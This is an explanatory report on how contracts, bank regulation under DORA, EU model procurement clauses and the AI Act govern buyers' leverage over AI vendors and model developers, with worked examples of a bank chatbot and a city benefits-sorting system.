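When an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI emails the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on thirty days' notice. But a change in a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily reduce its functionality, and a new version that gives medical advice more freely might even count as an improvement. Anthropic promises thirty days' notice of changes to its terms but not to its models, so its contract wouldn't meet the hospital group's demand for thirty days' warning either.

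These contracts do not expressly include system cards or safety frameworks, which contain much of what developers say about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's agreement incorporates its service-specific terms, usage policies, and sharing and publication policy. Anthropic's lists its usage policy, supported regions, service-specific terms, data addendum and price list. If either company weakened its safety framework, a customer on standard terms would have little basis for a breach-of-contract claim. A regulator might still act if the company had misled the public.

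The developers can change the contracts too. Both give thirty days' notice, though OpenAI does so only for updates it considers material to the customer's rights or obligations. Changes needed to comply with the law can take effect sooner. If a customer has signed an order form with OpenAI, later updates generally don't apply to that order, except for newly launched features.

The order form also takes precedence over the other documents in OpenAI's agreement, and any terms in the customer's own purchase order are void. A customer that wants a promise about red teaming therefore needs to get it into the order form. Even then, the hospital could not enforce a promise made to the software firm, because the agreement gives third parties no rights.

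### Buying a model through a cloud company

A vendor that uses a model through a cloud company can still have a direct contract with the developer. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models, but Anthropic sells Claude. A Bedrock customer that uses Claude accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, so it has contracts with both Anthropic and AWS. Under the Spanish version of Google Cloud's service-specific terms, *Términos Específicos del Servicio*, an authorised reseller takes the customer's place for most purposes.

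Vendors pass these terms on to their own customers. In its *Additional AI Terms* (2026), the business-software company Hyland makes the models it provides through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and any terms set by the model's developer, so its customers have to follow two links to find out what they have accepted.

In June 2026, Bedrock customers found that a model developer could also change how AWS handled their data. For earlier models, prompts and answers had stayed inside AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only if they agreed to send both to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review. The security research firm Securosis complained in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that "the broker is now a passthrough". AWS attributed the retention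 and review requirements to Anthropic.

AWS later relabelled that setting as legacy. AWS's *Data retention* describes a newer setting under which AWS's own staff review the content instead of the developer, who does not receive it. Customer complaints may have prompted the change, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

The dispute also involved a tradeoff between privacy and safety monitoring. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS keeps the Fable traffic to look for misuse. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that an automated filter has flagged, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. A customer that negotiates zero retention gets more privacy but leaves less evidence for detecting attempts to misuse the model.

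### How AI vendors' contracts compare with other software contracts

The best-known figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, Stanford CodeX, 2025) compares AI vendors' terms with those of the wider SaaS market. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* adds the market figure for indemnities.

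| Share of contracts in which... | AI vendors | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| the vendor may use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| the vendor's liability is capped | 88% | 81% |
| the customer's liability is capped | 38% | 44% |
| the vendor covers third-party intellectual-property claims | 33% | 58% |
| the vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
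| the vendor commits to following all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

These numbers should be read with caution. Mack had limited, anonymised access to data from thousands of IT agreements, but she describes the AI portion only as "a sampling" and does not give its size. A sample of just 24 contracts could produce all the AI percentages, though so could a larger one. Mack is also TermScout's chief executive, according to an author's note to her *From Boilerplate to Architecture* (2026). TermScout sells contract certification, so it gains if buyers distrust uncertified contracts.

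The 92% figure is also easy to misread, because a vendor might use broad data rights only to compile usage statistics or fix faults, while PYMNTS's headline treats them as licences to train AI. UpGuard's figure for training by default is much lower, at about a fifth of the vendors using AI in ways that might involve personal data, which suggests that broad data rights should not be equated with training. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI clauses, including those on training data, out of its favourability scores because the market has not yet settled on a norm. The comparison is probably safer for older terms such as caps and indemnities.

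On several of these points, the large developers offer more than most of the sampled vendors do. OpenAI warrants that its service matches the documentation, Anthropic commits to following the laws that apply to its service, and both cover intellectual-property claims. When a buyer's terms are weak, the vendor may have received stronger protections from the developer and not passed them on.

### What large customers can negotiate

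Lawyers publish plenty of advice on what terms customers should ask for. Business Law Today (2024) advises companies that spend heavily on AI to negotiate over data ownership, security, warranties, indemnities, bias and liability. Juanita DeLoach, a partner at the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, recommends requiring notice before a model changes, according to PYMNTS. Much less is known about the terms customers get. OpenAI's standard agreement bars both sides from speaking publicly about it without written permission. Banks have an extra argument in these negotiations because the law requires them to obtain certain terms from their technology suppliers.

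One adapted contract is public, a version of OpenAI's agreement that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026. OpenAI promises not to train any model on an agency's content, except for the agency's own benefit, or otherwise exploit the content commercially unless the agency explicitly agrees. If OpenAI discontinues a service that an agency has paid for, the agency gets a partial refund. Both parties must sign any material change to the terms, and the government must consent to any material reduction in the service.

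OpenAI also dropped mandatory arbitration and the requirement that customers indemnify it. The liability cap no longer applies to deaths or injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence, which gives the company some financial reason to prevent them.

It is hard to tell how much of this the government won by bargaining. An addendum to the contract says that some standard terms were "inconsistent with procurement laws and regulations", an argument that a private company of the same size could not use. The government obtained no promise about red teaming, dangerous capabilities or the model's behaviour.

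The contract places its safety duties on the agencies. An agency that builds an application in OpenAI's government-authorised environment must moderate the application's use and tell OpenAI about notable spikes in severe abuse. It must restrict a chatbot to specified topics or ground the chatbot's answers in trusted documents. A person must review any code the agency generates with the model before it goes live.

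### Why the no-training promise spread

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November, already barred the company from using business customers' content to develop or improve its services. OpenAI and Anthropic now both include such a promise in their standard terms, so even small customers get it without negotiating.

Customer demand is the obvious explanation for OpenAI's promise. A company has good reason to keep its source code or client files out of a model that its competitors also use. PYMNTS reports that when Adobe's customers feared that new terms gave it broad rights over their work, Adobe clarified its policies and committed not to train AI on customer data. In November 2025, the design-software company Figma faced a proposed class action over claims that it had used customers' designs for training without permission. Figma denies this. Both cases show that customers care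 how their data is used, but they came after OpenAI's promise and cannot have caused it.

The law also discouraged training on customer data. Under the GDPR, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's instructions, so a developer acting simply as a client's processor could not train on the client's personal data for its own purposes. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies that quietly rewriting their privacy commitments to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. This warning came after OpenAI's 2023 terms and so cannot explain them, but it made a promise not to train on customer data riskier to withdraw. Neither the GDPR nor the warning fully explains that promise, which also covers business secrets that contain no personal data.

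Competition probably helped turn the promise into a standard term. The clearest parallel is copyright indemnity. Google Cloud put its indemnity into its public terms so that customers received it without amending their contracts, and Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes Anthropic following its rivals. Once one developer offers such a term to everyone, competitors without it have to explain its absence to prospective customers.

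The differences between products suggest that customers' demand mattered most. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products can use conversations for training, depending on the user's settings, even though the companies also compete for those users and privacy law also protects them. Individual consumers don't send vendor questionnaires or have lawyers read the terms. The comparison is imperfect because a developer usually has a different legal role when it serves consumers directly.

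Business customers do not always get the promise by default either. The AWS (2026) service terms allow the company to use content processed by the AI features of Amazon Connect, its call-centre product, to improve that product, and to use content that isn't personal data to improve Amazon's AI more widely. Customers can opt out, but they have to know about the clause and change a setting.

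## Banks, which must by law bind their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, prescribes terms for banks' technology contracts. Banks in the EU therefore have less freedom than most private buyers to sign a contract without an audit right when the supplier refuses one. They also have more leverage, because a supplier that rejects the prescribed terms risks losing every bank in the EU as a customer. DORA also covers insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Its purpose is to keep them all running through cyberattacks and computer failures, which limits what it requires them to demand from an AI supplier.

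### The terms a bank has to obtain

Article 30 sets minimum terms for every technology contract and adds stricter ones when the service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or if its failure or defective performance would cause the bank to breach its licence conditions.

| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
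|---|---|---|
| Performance | A description of service levels | Precise targets, and a duty to report developments that could affect them |
| Incidents | Help for the bank, free or at a price fixed in advance | Tested contingency plans |
| Inspection | Cooperation with supervisors | Unrestricted access and audit for the bank and its supervisor, and participation in simulated attacks |
| Subcontracting | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical services | The same audit rights over subcontractors that underpin the service |
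| Data | Where the supplier processes it, notice before that changes, and its return at the end | No specific addition |
| Ending the contract | Termination rights and notice periods | An exit plan with a transition period |

The entry on subcontractors comes from separate EU technical standards and is in effect a flow-down clause required by law. Article 30 also requires a single written document in a "downloadable, durable and accessible format", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*. Terms on a web page that the supplier can rewrite are hard to reconcile with that requirement.

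Nothing in the table requires a model to behave safely. The closest item is the performance targets, which may be qualitative as well as quantitative. A bank could use them to cap the share of wrong answers a chatbot gives, or to require the chatbot to refuse to discuss another customer's account. But a contract that promises only 99.9% availability and a fast response to faults also contains performance targets.

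DORA requires the parties to consider standard clauses written by public authorities. In September 2024 somebody asked the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, which authorities would write them. EIOPA's *DORA117* (2024) lists the question as rejected. Banks and suppliers brought their own drafts, and lawyers warned of a "battle of the forms", according to Risk.net's *Dora flood pitches banks against vendors*. Some banks made late requests that had nothing to do with resilience. In March 2026 a supervisor complained, in a conference publication by the financial regulation think tank Eurofi (2026), that some banks were still behind in renegotiating contracts. Banks had meanwhile become more dependent on these suppliers, with cloud services rising from about 4% of their IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025.

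### A customer-service tool, from the bank to the developer

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt buys a chatbot for its customers from a small software company. The company runs the chatbot on Anthropic's Claude, which it rents through Google Cloud. FF News reports that one bank, Revolut, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 for customer support and work on financial crime.

The bank must first decide whether the chatbot supports a critical function. It probably doesn't if it only explains fees and opening hours, but the bank would struggle to justify that answer if customers depend on it at night to block stolen cards. DORA leaves this judgement to the bank, but some vendors put their preferred answer in the contract. CodeRabbit's *DORA Addendum*, for an AI tool that reviews software code, has the parties acknowledge that the service does not directly support any critical or important function. According to a guide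 from the translation company DeepL, its own *DORA Addendum* starts from the same general assumption, though DeepL tells customers to make their own assessment. The vendors may often be right, but they also benefit, because a non-critical label removes the strictest terms.

Suppose the bank decides that its chatbot is critical and the vendor accepts every term in the table. Google Cloud is prepared for most of those terms. Google Cloud's *EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* offers financial customers information about how the company selects and monitors its own subcontractors, as well as support with risk management. Microsoft shows customers which of its contract terms answers each provision of Article 30 and the subcontracting standards. These materials are for financial firms that buy directly from Google or Microsoft, so the Frankfurt vendor would have to obtain equivalent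 terms for itself. If it did, the cloud provider would also have duties on data location, incident help, audit and exit.

The bank's audit rights are less likely to extend to Anthropic. Anthropic's standard commercial terms contain no audit right, so the vendor has none to pass to the bank unless it negotiates one. By contrast, Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud require the vendor to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its users follow Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic also receives data on usage volume to monitor compliance.

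Data protection is the exception, because the GDPR already requires suppliers to pass their obligations on to subcontractors. In a draft addendum for customers who switch on Claude, the German software company BRYTER (2026) remains liable if Anthropic breaches its data-protection duties. BRYTER also promises to warn customers if Anthropic loses its certification under the framework for sending personal data from the EU to the US, and customers may then stop using Claude immediately. The Frankfurt bank could expect similar protection for its customers' messages, but this would not cover a chatbot that persuades a customer to send money to a fraudster.

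The bank then has a chatbot that it considers critical and a supplier chain that does not meet the legal requirements. It can press the vendor to negotiate with Anthropic, make the chatbot less critical by moving card-blocking to another system, or abandon the purchase. Moving card-blocking would make customers safer without any change at Anthropic.

### What an audit right lets the bank see

A bank with full audit rights over its cloud provider could check who has access to its data, inspect a data centre and see whether the backups work. DORA lets the bank and provider agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, which matters when thousands of companies share the same machines.

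Banks have struggled to obtain even these rights. In 2025, *Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights*, also from Risk.net, described banks trying to extend their scrutiny of critical suppliers before the authorities had named any supplier as critical. A head of technology risk at a global bank said DORA was "slightly too early for its time".

A developer normally offers documents in place of an inspection. OpenAI promises security audit reports in its standard terms and publishes a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The bank couldn't learn from any of these documents how often the model produces a made-up fee, or whether a caller can get it to reveal someone else's balance. The wording of Article 30 doesn't limit audits to security, so a bank could ask for the developer's red-teaming records, but it would need a contract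 that gives it access to the company holding them.

DeepL doesn't face that obstacle, since it trains its own translation models and sells them directly to financial firms. Its customers get one audit a year, on site if they wish, and can arrange more at their own expense. However, the data-processing agreement governs these audits, which suggests they focus on data handling. DeepL gives two weeks' notice before changing a subcontractor that handles customers' data, but its guide mentions no such notice for a new translation model. Customers can't audit the subcontractors themselves, because those companies "are not party to your agreement with DeepL". DeepL audits the critical ones on customers' behalf.

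The largest specialist developers mostly advertise to banks the same data and security protections that other business customers get. OpenAI also advertises logs that banks can export for their own audits. Neither OpenAI's sales page for financial firms nor Anthropic's *Claude for financial services* mentions a DORA addendum, though either company may provide one elsewhere or on request.

### The suppliers that supervisors oversee directly

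Besides regulating contracts, DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and SAP. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral are not on the list.

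Several companies on the list belong to groups that train models. Google Cloud's announcement of its designation, *A new era* (Manfra and Brady, 2025), carried an advertisement for Gemini 3. But the supervisors designated Google Cloud as a supplier of technology services, and oversight aims to make those services resilient, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Google could meet that aim with a model that never goes offline, even if the model frequently gives bad advice.

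The authorities chose the 19 using registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. If banks copy the vendors' usual "non-critical" label for AI tools into these registers, the developers behind those tools may look less important to supervisors than they are.

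At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for the list in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). There is no timetable. Developers might welcome designation because it would reassure banks that are nervous about relying on them.

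Designation would give supervisors access that a bank's contract seldom provides. A lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, with fines in some circumstances. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Under DORA, authorities can therefore use the threat of lost business to press a supplier to comply, even where no single bank would risk confronting it.

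The reach of this power outside Europe is uncertain. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control it gives over US cloud companies, since some entries on the list are European subsidiaries. The same problem could arise with an AI developer. Customers in the European Economic Area contract with an Irish company under OpenAI's data terms (OpenAI, 2025), but decisions about training and releasing models are largely made in California.

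### Supervisors' warnings about AI models

*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (July 2026), from the European Supervisory Authorities, specifically warns that the most advanced AI models, as a class, can quickly find and exploit software flaws, including flaws in infrastructure that many firms share. This is close to severe risk, since an attack on several banks at once could spread through the financial system. The proposed measures all strengthen the firms that could be attacked, which should list their software, install security fixes faster, keep backups and rehearse for attacks that disable several systems together. The statement leaves duties on the developers of the riskiest models to the EU's AI Act.

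Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) points out that it does not bind suppliers either. But the law firm expects banks to ask AI suppliers more detailed questions, including how they govern model development and how open they are about a model's limitations and failures. Those questions would go further than most of DORA's contract terms. The authorities are also adding AI risks to their 2027 examinations of the designated suppliers.

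British supervisors have also focused on dependence. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few AI providers could create systemic risk if banks could not switch providers quickly. The UK has its own regime for critical suppliers, but LexisNexis' *Amazon, Google named by EU among ‘critical’ tech providers for finance industry* reported in November 2025 that the UK had not yet named any. British and EU supervisors agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

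A 1962 law lets US federal banking agencies examine services that outside companies perform for banks. In October 2025, the New York Department of Financial Services advised firms to consider contract clauses on how a supplier may use AI and whether the supplier may train models with the firm's data.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has paid more attention to how models perform. Its December 2024 paper described banks adding performance guarantees, audit rights and notice of new AI features to their suppliers' contracts, and testing bought models themselves. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on fairness, human oversight, testing and third-party AI. These would bind the financial firm, which would still have to get the necessary information from its supplier.

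### Banks asked developers for access

The clearest public dispute between European banks and a model developer took place in spring 2026, over the banks' lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* attributes the gap between American and European access to Anthropic's commercial decision about the programme's scope. It adds that DORA requires some banks to undergo simulated attacks but gives them no right to the best tools for running them. Payment Expert (2026) argued that banks needed the strongest systems because criminals were adopting AI too.

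The banks had a safety reason for wanting Mythos, which was to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did. But they were asking Anthropic to widen access to a dangerous capability that it was restricting.

Later in 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign users' access to Anthropic's most powerful models. Risk.net's *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that foreign banks responded by looking for additional suppliers, and that some European regulators privately worried about concentration. In November the European Central Bank publicly told financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, arrange fallbacks and monitor models more closely, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

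Banks sometimes mention safety when they explain a purchase. On Anthropic's sales page, Citi lists a "focus on safety and reliability" among its reasons for choosing Claude, after the model's planning and coding abilities. Another customer on the page says data privacy is always its customers' first concern. Anthropic selected both testimonials, so they are weak evidence of what banks demand in private. Citi's testimonial also doesn't describe a contract term or a change that Anthropic made.

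According to the public record, banks and their supervisors have used this unusual leverage mainly to demand continuity and security. On the four-step test, those demands pass the first two steps and often reach the cloud provider. Demands about the model's behaviour usually fail at the first step because DORA does not require banks to make them. The fallbacks the European Central Bank recommends could strengthen banks' bargaining position, because a bank that can switch models within days can more credibly threaten to leave a developer over a safety failure.

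## The European Union's model clauses for buying AI

A city in the EU can copy a free set of model clauses for AI contracts from the Public Buyers Community, a European Commission network for people who handle public purchasing. No equivalent of DORA prescribes which terms a city's AI contracts must contain. The clauses turn the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of high-risk systems into promises to the buyer. They cover accuracy, testing and human control in much more detail than DORA does, but they bind only the vendor that signs them.

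### From Amsterdam's terms to the 2025 version

The clauses began as the City of Amsterdam's terms for buying algorithms. According to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, many ethics guidelines named transparency as a principle, and the city wanted to turn that principle into contract terms. Prinsen and Naves (2023) report in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* that Amsterdam asked its suppliers for technical transparency (how the algorithm works), procedural transparency (how the supplier developed and applied it) and explainability (why it produced a particular result). NGI dates the start of this work to late 2019, while the later EU drafts date the clauses to 2018.

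The first European draft combined the duties for high-risk systems in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with articles from Amsterdam's terms (Naves, 2023, *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI*). The September 2023 revision added rules on sharing data, a light version for less risky systems, and annexes where buyers could write their own requirements, according to Living-in.EU's *New version of Procurement Clauses of AI now available*. The community translated this revision into the EU's official languages.

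The current version appeared on 5 March 2025, after the EU adopted the AI Act. The Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* consists of a full set for high-risk systems, a light set for other systems, and a commentary. Buyers use all three voluntarily and at their own risk. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission".

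The Public Buyers Community warned in 2023 that the clauses do not cover liability, payment or applicable law, so the buyer also has to supply those terms. The clauses do not set an order of precedence either, so the buyer must make sure the vendor's standard terms do not override them.

Most of the 2025 changes aligned the wording with the Act, but some changed what a buyer gets by default. Quality management and a conformity check before delivery were optional in the high-risk draft by Naves (2023), *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and are now standard. The duty to explain individual decisions, which came from Amsterdam, went from standard to optional. In 2023 the vendor had to help the city tell a person which factors mattered most and what would have to change for a different outcome. The 2025 text no longer mentions what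 would have to change, even for cities that choose the option. The light set still makes explanation mandatory, according to a comparison in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*. A city that keeps the defaults could therefore get a stronger right to explanations for a less risky system than for a high-risk one.

### A city buys a system for sorting benefit claims

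Suppose a city wants software to sort applications for housing benefit. A small European vendor offers a product that reads each form and its attachments, flags missing documents, estimates whether the applicant qualifies, and moves urgent or doubtful cases up the caseworkers' queue. The vendor rents the underlying general-purpose model from an American developer on the developer's standard business terms. The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, so the city attaches the high-risk clauses to its contract.

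| Duty | Article of the clauses | Article of the AI Act | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 2 | 9 | The vendor |
| Data governance | 3 | 10 | The vendor's own data |
| Documentation and instructions | 4 | 11 and 13 | The vendor, with some help from the developer |
| Logging | 5 | 12 and 19 | The vendor's logs |
| Transparency | 6 | 13 | The vendor |
| Human oversight | 7 | 14 | The vendor and the city's staff |
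| Accuracy, robustness and security | 8 | 15 | The vendor |
| Rights over data | 15 to 17 | No direct counterpart | Partly to the developer |
| Audit by the buyer | 20 | No direct counterpart | The vendor's premises |

The risk management clauses require the vendor, before delivery, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds set in advance. For example, the product might misread a handwritten rent figure or misjudge applicants who write in a second language. The vendor can test for both without the developer's help, and the city can insist on tests in its own offices. But the vendor decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only the product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Severe risks fall outside the clauses, so nobody has to find out whether the underlying model would help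 someone build a biological weapon.

**Data governance.** The vendor promises that the data used to develop the system are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A drafting note warns that this article assumes the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to the data. The vendor has the sample claims it used to adjust and test its product, but not the text the American company used to train the model. It can limit the promise to its own data, which would be honest but would leave out most of the data behind the product, or it can sign the full promise without being able to check it.

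The vendor must give the city instructions, a description of the system's design and signed test reports. An annex also requires the vendor to describe any pre-trained third-party systems, how it integrated or modified them, and the licence or contract that covers them. The city therefore learns which model it is buying and on what terms the vendor uses it, but the vendor depends on the model's developer for information about the developer's own tests.

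**Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and the vendor must keep the logs it controls. If an applicant complains, the city should be able to use these logs to establish what the product received and how it ranked the claim. The vendor's logs may not include records on the developer's servers, because a firm using a model through an online interface typically has no access to logs at the model's end (Schnurr 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*).

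**Transparency and human oversight.** Caseworkers must be able to interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system safely. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. The vendor can build the controls and train the staff without the developer's help. These may be the most useful safety terms in the clauses, although they achieve little if the city gives caseworkers only thirty seconds to review each claim.

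**Accuracy and security.** The city sets the accuracy levels. It might let the product mark at most 2% of complete applications as incomplete, with a separate limit for applicants writing in a second language. The vendor must meet those levels until the contract ends. If the developer replaces the model and errors double, the vendor is in breach and must correct the problem immediately, but the developer has broken no promise to the city. The security annex names "model poisoning", which means tampering with pre-trained components, but the vendor cannot inspect the developer's training process for it.

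The clauses also may not cover a change of model. The vendor must repeat the conformity check when the system is "Substantially Modified by the Supplier", but a vendor could argue that a change made by the developer does not count. The clauses also don't require advance notice of such a change. The vendor must tell the city about corrective action, but the clauses set no deadline in hours or days, so this is only a weak form of incident notice.

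**Rights over data.** The vendor may use the city's data only to perform the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise, and must destroy the data on request. The large developers' standard terms already cover part of this duty by barring training on business customers' content without the customers' agreement. Destruction is harder to guarantee, because a vendor using one of Anthropic's most capable models would need an exception for the 30-day minimum retention.

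**Audit.** The city can audit the vendor once a year or after a substantial modification, interview its staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. The city pays any outside auditor it hires. It also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for the vendor's costs, unless the audit finds that the vendor broke the clauses. These rights are generous, but unlike a bank's rights under DORA for critical services, they don't extend beyond the vendor.

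The model clauses don't require the vendor to pass any of these duties on to its suppliers, and they mention third-party models only in the annexes. The city could add such a requirement, but the vendor would then have to persuade a much larger company to change its standard terms.

### The AI Act's own routes to the model developer

Article 25(4) of the Act addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, to make a written agreement with the companies whose products it builds into the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, covered "components" without naming models. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* adds "AI model" to the list, so the American developer can hardly argue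 that the rule doesn't apply to model suppliers.

The vendor in the example has a direct contract with the developer, so an agreement is at least possible. It would have no such contract if it bought access from a software company that had built the model into its own product. For such chains, Schnurr considers a bilateral arrangement, in which the vendor would sign a separate agreement with every supplier, including ones it may not be able to identify, and a sequential one, in which each company would deal only with its immediate supplier and pass the information along. Schnurr prefers the sequential arrangement as more practical, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not cover what companies further up the chain owe each other.

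Schnurr would also limit what the vendor can demand. A request should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and it is easier to justify the more the component affects the system's risks. The benefits vendor would have a strong case under that test, because the rented model does most of the reading and judging. But Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. A developer could then avoid the duty with one sentence in its usage policy, as long as it actually turned such customers away. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a series that received support or input from members including Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in keeping suppliers' duties narrow. Schnurr states that the views are the author's own.

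Under another part of Article 25, a city that skipped the vendor and used a general-purpose chatbot to judge benefit claims would itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that the vendor would have had. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The 2026 amendments added this list, which is close to what a careful buyer would want from any developer. However, the original provider does not have to supply these things if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

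### What the developer tells the vendor and what only officials see

Article 53 places duties directly on the developer, so they do not depend on the vendor's bargaining power. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to give firms that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Trade secrets remain protected. The minimum contents, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include the tasks the model is meant for, its usage policy, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results.

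The developer must also keep a fuller technical file covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. It has to share this file only on request, and only with national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, combines both sets of duties in a single documentation form. The form marks which items go to firms building on the model and which go only to the authorities.

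For the benefits system, the city would want to know how the developer looked for bias in its training data and how the model performed in evaluations, but this information goes in the authorities' file, along with the reasons for the main design choices. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the file also describes red teaming and the training meant to make the model behave as intended. The developer may publish some of this in a system card, but Article 53 gives neither the vendor nor the city a right to the file.

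According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can have the AI Office request information on their behalf when they need it for supervision. An official investigating the benefits system could therefore know more about its underlying model than the vendor or the city does. One reason to keep some of the file confidential is that details of a model's weaknesses would also help an attacker. Schnurr suggests that a regulator or a trusted third party could check sensitive material and vouch for it to the vendor, but Article 25(4) alone does not currently provide a legal basis for this.

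A vendor can complain to the European Commission if a developer withholds information that it owes the vendor. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), open since July, covers alleged breaches of the developer's documentation duties and, for the most capable models, its duties on evaluation, serious incidents and cybersecurity. This gives a small vendor some leverage that its contract does not. But the vendor has to identify itself and give reasons for its complaint, and it may hesitate to report a company its product depends on. The city cannot use the channel unless the city itself builds on the model.

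### The high-risk duties now start in December 2027

The Act's duties for high-risk systems such as the benefits sorter were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. Article 53 already applies, but Article 25 is among the high-risk rules, so vendors should not expect to rely on its written agreements before December 2027.

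*AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk AI used by public authorities. A benefits system that goes into service before December 2027 could fall into that group if its design doesn't change significantly.

The delay makes the model clauses more useful. They are described in their commentary, as quoted in the Oregon State Bar's guide, as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". A city that signs a contract today can bind the vendor to human oversight and accuracy testing a year or more before the law does. Once the Act fully applies, the vendor will owe most of these duties anyway, and the clauses will mainly give the city its own means of enforcing them, along with audit and data rights that the Act does not provide.

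### Whether the clauses are an "empty regulatory shell"

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells makes the same objection to the 2023 and 2025 EU clauses as he does to the UK's "regulation by contract". His main example is accuracy and security. Article 8 requires an "appropriate level" of each and leaves the details to two annexes. The accuracy annex contains only an instruction to describe the required levels, and the security annex is little better.

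A city without specialists will probably fill in the blanks by referring to a technical standard or asking bidders to propose their own figures, which in Sanchez-Graells's view makes it a "rule-taker". The benefits vendor might offer 95% accuracy on its own test claims, and could meet that target even if most of the errors fell on applicants who write in a second language. A city with the expertise to spot this problem could probably have written its own terms, so the clauses give the least help to cities without that expertise, which need it most. Relying on standards is also difficult for now, since Schnurr reported in June 2026 that the ones planned under the Act were late.

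Sanchez-Graells also worries that a buyer who wants an easy purchase has a reason to decide that its system isn't high-risk and use the light set, which has no audit article. Officials who believe the clauses have dealt with the problem may also feel less need for the independent authority he favours. He found the 2025 commentary of little help in applying the clauses and wants a library of developed options for each annex.

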